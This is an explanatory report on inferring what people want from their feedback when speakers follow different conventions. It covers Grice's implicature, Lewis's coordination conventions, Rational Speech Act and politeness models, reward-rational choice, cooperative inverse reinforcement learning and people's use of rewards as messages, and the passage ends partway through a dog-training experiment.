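# Interpreting human feedback and instructions when speakers follow different conversational conventions

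## Background: what is said, what is meant, and what a convention is

People tell AI systems what they want mostly in words, by giving instructions, praising or criticising results, and turning down suggestions. The system has to infer what they want from those words, and people who want the same thing do not all choose the same words. Work on this inference draws on pragmatics, the study of how people mean more than their sentences state, and on probability theory, which gives rules for reasoning from evidence to its causes.

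Suppose a scheduling assistant proposes moving Thursday's meeting to Friday morning, and the person answers, "It might be difficult." One speaker means that someone would have to find a room or ask a colleague, and she would welcome the move if the assistant can sort that out. Another speaker means no. She thinks a bare "no" is rude and expects any competent listener to catch the refusal, so a message an hour later saying that the assistant has found a room would baffle her. The assistant can't tell from the words alone whether to look for a room or drop the plan, and either choice would fail one of the speakers.

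### Saying and implicating

The standard account of how people convey more than they state goes back to a lecture that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*. Grice separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates, and coined the noun "implicature" for the second. In his opening example, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, B has said only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but has implicated something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might give in to the temptations of the job.

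A listener can work out what is meant from what is said because talk is normally a joint effort. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each party should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He divided the maxims under this principle into four groups. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs (and, he added with some doubt, no more). Under Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Relation is the maxim "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. He thought these expectations also apply outside talk. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

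Implicatures often arise when a speaker's words, taken alone, seem to break a maxim, but the listener has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The reader assumes that the teacher could say more and knows that more is wanted. The reader therefore infers from the omission that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but is reluctant to write it down.

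The same reasoning does not fully show what the person meant in the meeting example. The assistant asked whether to move the meeting, and she talked about difficulty, which on its face does not answer the question. If she is cooperating, her remark is equally relevant whether she thinks the difficulty settles the matter, in which case she has refused, or thinks it is the next thing for the assistant to deal with. Grice held that when several suppositions would each make the words consistent with the cooperative principle, the implicature is indeterminate between them.

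Grice also listed what a listener needs to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and that all of this is available to both parties and both know or assume so. The meeting case doesn't meet the last requirement. Each of the two speakers assumes that the listener knows how people like her decline things, but a listener who grew up with the other habit doesn't.

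In the lecture, Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that people normally observe and that may also produce implicatures, but he left it outside his scheme. He also stated the maxims as though the purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, while admitting that this was too narrow and that the scheme had to cover influencing and directing other people's actions. Both points matter for machines that take feedback, because much of what people tell an assistant is meant to direct its actions, and a good deal of it is polite.

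Grice was also unsure why people follow the maxims. His "dull" answer was that they learned to in childhood and never lost the habit. He hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable for anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, but he did not claim to have done so. The answer affects how much variation to expect. If reason alone supports the maxims, speakers should share them and differ mainly in background and in how much they value politeness. If the maxims are habits from childhood, people raised differently could learn different ones.

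A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "It might be difficult, but let's do it" is consistent, which shows that refusal is not part of the literal meaning of "it might be difficult". Some implicatures, which Grice called generalised, accompany a form of words so regularly that they hold unless something unusual blocks them. If a speaker always declines by naming a difficulty, the refusal may have become something like a generalised implicature for her, and she may no longer be aware that she is hinting.

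### Conventions as solutions to coordination problems

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis developed a theory for questions such as why one group of people would settle on "no" and another on "it might be difficult." He built it out of coordination problems, in which two or more people each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices, and each person tries to choose according to what the others will do. For example, if a telephone call is cut off, the two people get the connection back only if one calls while the other waits, and it matters little to either of them who does which. Drivers on a two-lane road face a problem of the same form, and Lewis thought people adopting a language do too.

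Each of these cases has more than one equilibrium, which is a combination of actions in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own action. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another. A convention selects one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) distinguishes conventions from mere regularities. Everybody eats and breathes, but these are not conventions, whereas driving on the right in the United States is. A convention also doesn't require people to have agreed to it. Lewis was answering W. V. Quine, who had argued that the conventions of language could not have been founded by agreement, since people would have needed a language to agree in.

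Refusing fits this pattern. Suppose a speaker can have one of two habits. With the direct habit she says "no" to refuse and keeps "it might be difficult" for real obstacles. With the indirect habit she says "it might be difficult" to refuse, and when there is a real obstacle she says something like "let me see what I can do". The listener can interpret her by either rule. With invented payoffs, 1 for each party when the listener gets her meaning and 0 when the listener misses it, the choices look like this:

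| | Listener assumes the direct habit | Listener assumes the indirect habit |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker has the direct habit | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Speaker has the indirect habit | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matched cells are equilibria, and the table gives no reason to prefer either. In practice, the two habits probably have different drawbacks, since a plain "no" is quick but may sting, and a hint spares feelings but is easier to miss. In one version of Lewis's example of two people trying to meet, they care where they go, but much less than they care about meeting, so every meeting place is still an equilibrium. Similarly, both ways of refusing can persist, each among people who expect it, as long as getting the message across matters more than its tone.

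Not everyone accepts Lewis's account. *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) sums up his definition as a regularity in behaviour that is sustained by preferences and expectations and has a possible alternative, then sets out to show that a convention is no such thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records that Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson deny that convention sheds any light on language. This dispute matters little to someone building a listener, because the useful part of Lewis's account is the modest claim that more than one habit can work and that each works because listeners expect it. A listener who expects the wrong habit will misunderstand the speaker, even if both are being reasonable.

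*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* reports that Lewis's book is also generally credited with the first rigorous analysis of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Grice's fifth item requires something close to this, but a new assistant and a new user lack common knowledge of each other's habits.

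Lewis's conventions belong to groups, but an assistant deals with one person at a time. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single individual can also have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that help past and future selves coordinate. A looser sense than either is enough for interpreting feedback. A speaker's convention is her regular way of choosing a reply, given what she wants and the context she is in. She may have picked it up from her family or her trade, or it may be hers alone. Unlike Lewis's notion, this one does not require the listener to share the habit, and this report is concerned with cases where the listener doesn't.

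### Convention and preference

A speaker's preference is what she wants, such as a meeting on Thursday rather than Friday. When a system has to compare outcomes numerically, its designers write the preference as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Preference and convention are easiest to tell apart when one changes and the other stays the same. If the indirect speaker joins a blunt team and starts saying "no", she still wants the same schedule as before. If she keeps her old habit but her Friday frees up, both her words and the schedule she wants change.

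The line between preference and convention blurs when people want to spare someone's feelings, because that is also a want and it shapes what they say. Here it belongs with the convention, because it affects how she answers the proposal but not which day she would like. Any wishes she has about how an assistant talks to her are preferences in the full sense, and a system can satisfy or frustrate them like any others.

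### From the reply to the preference

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible cause in light of the evidence. It multiplies how probable each cause was beforehand by how probable the evidence would be if that cause were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose it rains on 20 of every 100 days, and a colleague who reads the forecast brings an umbrella on 18 of the 20 wet days and 8 of the 80 dry ones. If you see her walk into your windowless office with the umbrella, the probability of rain rises from 20 percent to 18/26, or about 69 percent, because 18 of the 26 days she carries it are wet. A second colleague carries an umbrella every day, so seeing him with one leaves the probability at 20 percent. The umbrella is evidence of rain only in the first case, because the two colleagues have different habits.

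Replace the weather with what a person wants and the umbrella with what the person says, and the rule becomes:

P(preference | reply, context, convention) ∝ P(preference | context) × P(reply | preference, context, convention)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the bar means "given". The first factor on the right is the listener's belief before the reply. It leaves out the convention because we assume that how a person phrases things is not in itself a clue to what she wants. This assumption may not always hold. The second factor is the probability that a person with this preference and convention would answer in these words.

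That second factor is the speaker model, which the words alone don't supply. To infer that a person who said X wants Y, a listener needs a belief about how likely people who want Y are to say X, and how likely people who don't want Y are to say it. A system whose designers never wrote down a speaker model still behaves as if it had one. If it takes every reply at face value, it behaves as though everyone spoke directly. If it learned one average way of reading replies from a large group, it treats each new person as a sample of that group. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes models that make the speaker model explicit. In these models, a listener interprets an utterance by considering how likely the speaker would have been to produce it in each possible state of the world, which turns Grice's informal reasoning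 into something a computer can run.

Scontras and colleagues point out that if the first factor, the listener's prior belief, is strong enough, the listener can end up favouring a reading that the choice of words counts against. For example, an assistant that knows the person asked for the Friday slot last week might reasonably take "it might be difficult" as a remark about rooms, even from an indirect speaker.

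### Two ways to misjudge a speaker

In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas named this kind of trouble pragmatic failure, which she defined as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021). She distinguished pragmalinguistic failure, where the parties differ over how people conventionally phrase a speech act, from sociopragmatic failure, where they differ over what is socially appropriate. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, stresses that both types occur even between fluent speakers.

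An assistant that takes "it might be difficult" as a comment about logistics when it was a refusal has made the pragmalinguistic mistake, because it attached the wrong act to the phrase. Abbaschian cites another example from the intercultural literature, a routine Chinese greeting that translates as "Have you eaten?" and that English speakers may find intrusive. The sociopragmatic mistake can happen even when the assistant knows the phrase. Suppose a person's manager makes a proposal, and she answers "of course" because she does not think it is her place to turn a manager down. An assistant that assumes people feel free to refuse their managers will count this as enthusiasm. If the assistant instead suspects a refusal and asks, "So is that a no?", it forces her to say outright what she had taken care not to say.

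Both mistakes put a wrong number into the formula's second factor, but they need different corrections. Learning that a certain phrase means "no" for this speaker fixes the first. The second requires knowing how she sees the situation, including who outranks whom and how much is at stake in refusing, which a dictionary of her phrases would not contain. Either error can go unnoticed by both parties, and Abbaschian considers such misunderstandings the worst. An AI system placed between people has no social reason to hesitate over its own interpretation.

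To handle both speakers, the builder therefore has to start with a speaker model, a definite account of how a person with a given preference chooses among the available replies. The builder then has to find out how real speakers differ, since a model that assumes one fixed habit reproduces the original problem. Once the model allows for more than one convention, the assistant has to work out which one this person uses, often from the same replies that are supposed to reveal what she wants. It will have to act before it is sure, and sometimes asking her will be better than guessing. Finally, the builder has to test the assistant on people whose wishes are known independently of what they said to it. An assistant that treats every mention of difficulty as a refusal would get a perfect score on the indirect speaker's refusals and still drop meetings that the direct speaker was happy to move.

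## Modelling how a speaker chooses words, politeness included

A speaker model assigns a probability to every reply a person might give. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by counting how often people give each reply. Rational speech act (RSA) models instead derive them from assumptions about what the speaker is trying to achieve, so they also cover remarks that nobody has counted. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic version in 2012 for a simple game, and Scontras and colleagues use the same game to explain the model's three layers.

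### From the literal listener to the pragmatic listener

Three objects lie on a table: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", to help a listener pick it out.

The reasoning starts from an imagined literal listener, L0, who knows what the words mean and nothing about why people choose them:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × M(u, s)

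Here s is the state of the world, meaning which object the speaker has in mind, and u is the utterance. P(s) is the probability the listener gave that state before hearing anything. M(u, s) is the literal meaning of the utterance, 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it is false. On hearing "blue", L0 rules out the green square and gives each blue object a probability of one half.

The speaker, S1, chooses her word by its likely effect on L0:

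S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u; s)), where U(u; s) = ln L0(s | u) − C(u)

U is the utterance's utility, or how well it serves the speaker. Its first part, the natural logarithm of L0(s | u), is 0 when L0 would give the right state a probability of 1, and falls as that probability falls. C(u) is the utterance's cost, for example its length. The exponential function, exp, turns utilities into positive weights, and the ∝ sign means that these are rescaled into probabilities. The number α controls how random the speaker's choice is. At α = 0 she picks utterances at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the one with the highest utility.

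With α at 1 and equal costs, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, because L0 assigns the blue circle a probability of 1 given "circle" and one half given "blue". A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" and "square" equally often, because both words give the blue square the same probability.

The pragmatic listener, L1, works backwards from the word to the state:

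L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

L1 applies Bayes' rule as in the umbrella example, with S1 supplying the probability of the evidence, here the word he hears. When L1 hears "blue", he compares 1/2 for the square with 1/3 for the circle, which gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. He leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

His conclusion depends on which other words he thinks she had available. Suppose this speaker never uses the word "circle". Her only word for the blue circle is then "blue", so she always uses it for that object, and L1 should now give the circle a probability of 2/3 when he hears "blue". His best guess has flipped, even though the objects and the word are the same as before. Scontras and colleagues note that the field has not settled how to decide which alternatives to include, so a builder who leaves out a speaker's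 usual phrase can get the inference backwards even if the mathematics is correct.

When meanings are simply true or false and all states start out equally probable, the speaker's rule splits into three factors, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims: whether the utterance is true (Quality), how few states it leaves open (Quantity), and how little effort it takes to say (Manner). Raising α strengthens the second and third factors but doesn't change the first, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to a positive power. This speaker may be vague or long-winded but never says anything false, so she is a poor model of someone who might lie to be kind about a friend's poem.

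### Praise from a speaker who wants to be kind

To model a kind speaker, we add a second term to her utility. Suppose someone's work is good or bad with equal probability, and a reviewer can call it "good" or "bad". The literal listener trusts either word at 0.9, so after "good" he thinks the work is good with probability 0.9, and after "bad" with probability 0.1. The reviewer's utility is:

U(u; s) = ln L0(s | u) + w × L0(good | u)

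The first term rewards informing the listener, as before. The second rewards leaving him with a high opinion of his work. The social weight w sets how much that matters to the speaker. Costs are zero and α is 1.

For a reviewer with a social weight of 3 who thinks the work is bad, the word "good" gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(3 × 0.9), or about 1.49, and "bad" gets 0.9 × exp(3 × 0.1), or about 1.21, so she calls bad work "good" 55 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 99 percent for good work. A pragmatic listener who hears "good" from her concludes that the work is good with probability 0.99/(0.99 + 0.55), or 0.64.

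| Social weight | She calls good work "good" | She calls bad work "good" | Work is good, given "good" | Work is bad, given "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Her kindness makes praise weaker evidence and criticism stronger evidence. If the social weight kept rising, the probability after "good" would fall towards 0.5, because she would say "good" almost regardless of her opinion, while the probability after "bad" would rise to about 0.99. A listener who knows the weight can correct for it, but one who doesn't can't tell how much "good" should change his estimate.

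The speaker in this example can tell white lies only because the literal listener doesn't trust the words completely (the 0.9). With complete trust, calling bad work "good" would have a utility of minus infinity, and no finite social weight could make up for that. Models of polite speech therefore use graded meanings, where a word can be more or less true of a state.

### A third goal: looking both honest and kind

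Our reviewer can only be blunt or flattering, but real people also say things like "it wasn't terrible". In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) proposed that such remarks serve a third goal, because a speaker who can't be truthful and kind at once may still want the listener to see that she cares about both.

Their model needs one more layer. The speaker S1 now divides her effort between informing and pleasing, in proportions φ and 1 − φ:

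U(u; s, φ) = φ × ln L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s)] − C(u)

V(s) is how much the listener would value being in state s, and E[V(s)] is the average of that value over the states L0 considers possible after hearing u. A φ of 1 describes a speaker who only informs, and a φ of 0 one who only pleases. The pragmatic listener doesn't know φ, so he infers it together with the state:

L1(s, φ | u) ∝ P(s) × P(φ) × S1(u | s, φ)

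If he hears "amazing", either the poem was amazing or the speaker was being nice, and he can't settle which. "Terrible" is easier, since a speaker who wanted to please him would hardly have said it. Finally, a second-order speaker, S2, chooses her words with this suspicious listener in mind:

S2(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U_total)

U_total = ω_inf × ln L1(s | u) + ω_soc × E[V(s)] + ω_pres × ln L1(φ | u) − C(u)

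The three ω are the weights on her informational, social and self-presentational goals, and E now averages over L1's beliefs. The new term, ln L1(φ | u), is high when the utterance leads L1 to believe that her balance between informing and pleasing is φ, the balance she wants him to see. A speaker who wants to look purely honest does best with "it was terrible", and one who wants to look purely kind does best with lavish praise. "It wasn't terrible" suits a speaker who wants to look both honest and kind. Literally, it rules out only the worst, and a speaker with just one of the two goals would have had a better option.

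To test the model, Yoon and colleagues registered it and their analysis in advance, then recruited 202 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read, for example, that Bob had recited a poem and asked Ann, who knows about poems, how it was. They also saw Ann's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. They then picked what Ann would most likely say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Each participant did this for all 12 combinations of goal and rating. A separate group of 51 people judged what the eight phrases literally meant.

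As the researchers had predicted, participants chose more negated phrases for worse performances when Ann had both goals. Ratings affected negation differently when she had both goals than when she had only the informative one (an interaction of −1.33 in the statistical model, with a 95 percent interval from −1.69 to −0.98). The difference between having both goals and having only the kind one was smaller and less certain (−0.50, from −0.92 to −0.07).

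They then compared the full model with versions that lacked one or two goals. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the observed choices are under one model than under another, averaged over all the parameter values each model allows, so unneeded flexibility counts against a model. In the table, a negative log Bayes factor favours the full model.

| Speaker's goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor |
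|---|---|---|
| Informational, social, self-presentational | 0.97 | (reference) |
| Informational, self-presentational | 0.96 | −11.14 |
| Informational, social | 0.92 | −25.06 |
| Informational only | 0.83 | −274.89 |
| Social only | 0.22 | −885.52 |

The full model made the data at least 50,000 times as probable as the runner-up did, although the two explain almost the same share of the variance. Yoon and colleagues warn that the variance figures overstate how well several of the models fit, because people almost never chose certain phrases and any sensible model predicts this. The models' predictions differ when the poem is worth zero hearts and Ann wants to be both informative and kind. Participants strongly favoured "not terrible" and "not bad" in that case, and only the full model reproduced this preference.

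The fitted weights are less intuitive. The social goal got a weight of only 0.31 when Ann was supposed to be kind, 0.11 when she had both goals, and 0.02 when she was supposed to be informative. The self-presentational goal had the largest weight in all three cases (0.44, 0.54 and 0.62, in the same order), even though nobody had mentioned it to the participants. The researchers fitted one set of weights to each instruction using everyone's pooled answers, and the participants were predicting what Ann would say, so the weights shouldn't be read as measurements of individual people. The experiment supports the structure of the model, but it doesn't provide weights that a builder could assume for a new user.

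The restriction to eight phrases also matters. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used the same scenarios but let people and three language models answer in their own words. Of 1,248 responses, 527 evaluated the work with an adjective in the way Yoon and colleagues had studied, and only 35 of those used negation. So "it wasn't terrible" is a convenient example of indirect speech for lab studies, but people speaking freely mostly soften criticism in other ways, such as praising one part of the work and leaving out the rest.

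Adding those other ways to the model is hard. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the three-goal model to the answers of language models. When told to be informative or kind, the language models shifted their answers much more sharply than people did. When the researchers tried to go beyond the fixed list, the smaller language models had trouble producing alternatives that covered the whole range from bad to good. A language model could also replace the equations as the speaker model, but in the multiple-choice version of Zhao and Hawkins's study, language models from 2024 and earlier tended to put nearly all their answers on one phrase where people spread theirs over several. A listener who relied on such a speaker model would be too sure of what each phrase meant.

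### Friends, colleagues and bosses

In the model so far, Ann would talk the same way to a friend and to her boss. Yoon and colleagues left open how a social situation determines the weights. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022) studied this question in German in *Modeling Social Influences on Indirectness in a Rational Speech Act Approach*, using an earlier version of the model with only the informational and social goals. They followed Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, which holds that people speak less directly when the listener has power over them or is socially distant.

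First, 32 people judged the literal meaning of five German words, from "großartig" (amazing) to "schrecklich" (terrible). Then 84 others read about a woman giving her opinion of someone's hobby project, such as a cake. The listener was a close friend, a distant colleague, an easy-going boss or a dreaded boss. These participants first saw the woman's true opinion, from one to five hearts, and rated how directly she would answer, from 0 (very direct) to 100 (very indirect). Later they saw only her answer and estimated her true opinion.

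| Listener | Indirectness about one-heart work (median) | Hearts inferred from "großartig" (mean) | Social weight per heart, first version | Social weight per heart, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 34.5 | 4.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Easy-going boss | 69.5 | 4.46 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Distant colleague | 85.0 | 4.31 | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Dreaded boss | 98.5 | 3.69 | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Participants discounted praise much as the pragmatic listener does in the praise example. They took "großartig" to mean nearly five hearts when the speaker said it to a friend, and fewer than four when she said it to a boss she dreaded. Their reading of "schlecht" (bad) barely changed with the listener, ranging from 1.12 to 1.26 hearts, though the scale left little room to go lower. Indirectness was greater toward the distant colleague than toward the easy-going boss, which surprised Lumer and Buschmeier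 because earlier research had found clearer effects of power than of distance. The adjectives may partly explain this result, since "easy-going" and "dreaded" also indicate how likeable a boss is.

Lumer and Buschmeier built two versions of the model to test which parameter the relationship affects. In the first, the relationship changes φ, the balance between informing and pleasing. In the second, it changes the value of each extra heart to the listener. The two versions predicted almost the same answers, so the experiment could not show which was right. The predictions are close because, algebraically, both depend mainly on the weight on pleasing times the value of a heart, divided by the weight on informing. This ratio is the social weight from the praise example, measured per heart. The last two columns give the ratio calculated from the parameter values behind the predictions, and it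 is nearly the same in both versions. A builder can therefore use whichever version is easier to estimate.

Both versions explained only about 60 percent of the variance, and they did worst on the dreaded boss. The model's most probable rating matched the participant's answer 64 to 75 percent of the time for the other three listeners but 43 percent of the time for the boss, where predicting the average answer would have done better overall. Participants disagreed more about this listener than about the others, and one weight per relationship can't represent that disagreement. *Minding the Politeness Gap*, a British-American comparison built on the same models, lets some of these parameters differ between groups of speakers.

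### Do polite speakers calculate?

Much politeness doesn't seem to involve choosing an utterance for its expected effects, as these models assume. In 1989 the linguist Sachiko Ide distinguished "volition", in which speakers decide how to phrase something tactfully, from "discernment", in which they use the form that their role and the setting call for. Her main examples of discernment were Japanese honorifics. Critics replied that speakers also use honorifics to appear refined and well brought up, so using them can serve a goal too.

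Terkourafi (2023), in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research*, applies the objection to the three-goal model. People's standing with each other is at stake in everything they say, so the self-presentational goal would always have to be active. Speakers would have to consider what listeners think of them before every sentence, which she finds too laborious to be plausible. The model also fails to explain why a listener hardly notices "Can you open the window?" when he expects it, but does notice an unexpected honorific. She argues that much of the time speakers say what they are used to saying in a situation, and listeners find it polite because they are used to hearing it.

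She also objects to measuring the effort an utterance takes by its length. A stock phrase may be longer than the blunt alternative and still be easier to produce and understand because it is familiar. Familiarity varies between communities. Speakers of Standard Greek use diminutives and the polite plural more widely than speakers of Cypriot Greek, who may find the additional uses hypocritical or stand-offish. A model that counts only words would assign the phrase the same effort in both communities.

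Terkourafi proposes that speakers do reason about the listener's view of them, but to varying degrees, depending on the person and on how familiar the situation is. Her evidence comes from a 2014 experiment on irony by Nicola Spotorno and Ira Noveck, in which ironic remarks regularly followed a bad turn of events. All the participants read the ironic remarks slowly at first. The more socially inclined ones sped up in the second half, apparently because they had learned to expect irony after bad news and no longer had to work out each speaker's attitude. The others stayed slow. The finding shows that a shortcut can replace this kind of reasoning, but it concerns people reading irony. Extending it to people producing polite remarks is an analogy that still needs to be tested.

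Part of the objection misses its target, because Scontras and colleagues present RSA as an account of the problem speakers solve and make no claim about the steps in their heads. A habit can produce the same choices as a calculation. The complaint about cost is harder to deflect, since it affects the predictions. Scontras and colleagues describe a variant that could help, in which a factor for how easily each phrase comes to mind replaces the cost:

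S1(u | s) ∝ truth × informativity^α × salience(u)

In this version, α strengthens the speaker's preference for informative phrases but doesn't change their salience, so a very rational speaker can still use her favourite phrase. A model builder could give each speaker her own salience values to represent her habits without inventing a goal to explain them.

When circumstances change, an assistant needs to know whether a user is polite by calculation or by habit. Suppose a user softens all her criticism, and then learns that the assistant has no feelings to hurt. If she was softening it to spare the assistant's feelings, she should become blunter, and the assistant should start taking her praise closer to face value. If she softens out of habit, she will keep doing so, and an assistant that lowered its estimate of her social weight would overrate its own work.

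## Modelling feedback as evidence of what a person wants

The politeness models recover a speaker's opinion of one poem or one cake. An assistant has to know how a person would rank the things it could do, including things she has never commented on. Researchers call this reward inference or reward learning. The system starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each piece of feedback. This still requires a speaker model, which now has to cover clicks, edits and shoves as well as words.

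### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one recipe for all of these. They treat feedback as a choice that the person makes from a set of options C, even when nobody has listed the options for her. A reward function scores behaviour and can't score a sentence or a shove, so a grounding function ψ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The person then picks, with some noise, the option whose behaviour she values most:

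P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option she picked, r is her reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. The number β controls how random her choice is, as α did for the RSA speaker. The system uses this formula as its speaker model when it updates its belief.

A comparison is the simplest case. Suppose the scheduling assistant thinks she is equally likely to value the Friday slot at 1 and the Thursday slot at 0, or the reverse. It shows her both, so her possible choices are the slots themselves, and she picks Friday. With β at 2, a person who prefers Friday picks it with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or 0.88, and a person who prefers Thursday picks Friday by mistake with probability 0.12. Her choice therefore raises the assistant's probability that she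 prefers Friday from 0.5 to 0.88.

With corrections, the grounding has to fill in more of what the person prefers. In the standard case, a person pushes a moving robot arm away from something. Her options are all the pushes she could have given at that moment, but a push shifts the arm at only one point of its path. The system therefore bends the rest of the planned path smoothly through the new point, keeping the two ends fixed, and assumes she prefers that whole path to the ones other pushes would have produced. Editing an assistant's draft raises the same problem. If a user deletes an exclamation mark from the first line, the grounding determines whether the assistant learns about that line only or about every exclamation mark it might write for her.

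An instruction stands for all the behaviours consistent with it, each equally likely. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Suppose the robot can stay put or walk round the lake, and the person values one of these at 1 and the other at 0. She can say "keep out of the water", which fits both, or "stay there", which fits only the first. If she wants the robot to walk round, "keep out of the water" is worth 0.5 to her and "stay there" is worth 0, so at β = 2 she says "keep out of the water" 73 percent of the time. If she wants it to stay, the values are 0.5 and 1, and she says it 27 percent of the time. Hearing "keep out of the water" should therefore raise the robot's probability that she wants it to walk round from 0.5 to 0.73, although the literal meaning favours neither behaviour. This is the same kind of inference as L1's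 about the word "blue", and Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to RSA.

When a person gives several kinds of feedback, the system multiplies their probabilities together, using a separate β for each kind. Her choice of which kind to give can also be evidence. If she could have corrected the robot but switched it off instead, she probably thought nothing in its plan was worth keeping.

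In this formula, a speaker's convention is represented mostly by C and ψ. For the indirect speaker, "it might be difficult" stands for keeping the meeting on Thursday. For the direct speaker, it stands for finding a room and then moving the meeting to Friday. The formula works with either grounding but doesn't help choose between them. It also has no term for the listener's feelings, because it values an option only by the resulting behaviour. A person who softens her criticism out of kindness will therefore look careless. A system that fits β to her replies would give her a low value and learn slowly from her, even though it could have learned that she softens in a regular way. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system can get an unstated option set wrong, and that a bad model of the person may give it a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

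### When the person is trying to teach

So far the person has picked the option she values most. If she knows that the system is learning from her, she may do better by picking something else. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. They share a reward that depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and watches what the human does. Both players gain if the robot learns θ, even though neither has an explicit goal of teaching or learning.

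In their example, the human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

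By the same arithmetic, making one of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51 in total, and making two staples is worth 92 × (1 − θ). One of each is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than two of the other item when θ is below 51/92. It is therefore her best choice when θ is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5. So a robot that assumes she is ignoring it gives her a reason to take it into account, and it then slightly misreads her actions. The misreading does no harm here, because making 50 of each is the right response over the whole range, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

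Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot had to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations chosen to inform it than after demonstrations that simply collected reward. Programs played both parts, so the simulation shows that people have an incentive to give informative demonstrations but doesn't test whether they do. The theory also computes the best pair of strategies by assuming that the human and robot can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. The researchers admit that nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed strategy, and they leave open how two strangers would arrive at one, which is Lewis's coordination problem.

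### Treats and scoldings as messages

People do seem to teach when they hand out rewards. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner wants treats and does whatever brings the most of them over time. An action-signalling learner takes a treat as a message that the last step was right. It infers the behaviour π that the teacher is aiming for from all the feedback so far:

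P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π)

The symbol Π means that the probabilities for all the steps are multiplied together, and fᵢ is the teacher's response to action aᵢ in situation sᵢ.

One experiment tested whether people give feedback as a reward for the learner to maximise or as a message to it. Participants trained virtual dogs in a yard of nine tiles, where the dog was supposed to follow the path to the house without entering the garden. After each step, they moved a slider that ranged from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Rewarding every correct step creates a loophole. A dog that only wants treats can walk most of the way to the house, cut back through the garden, take two scoldings, and collect the praise again, without ever going inside. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise treats would avoid feedback that rewarded this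 loop overall, while a teacher sending messages wouldn't think about it.

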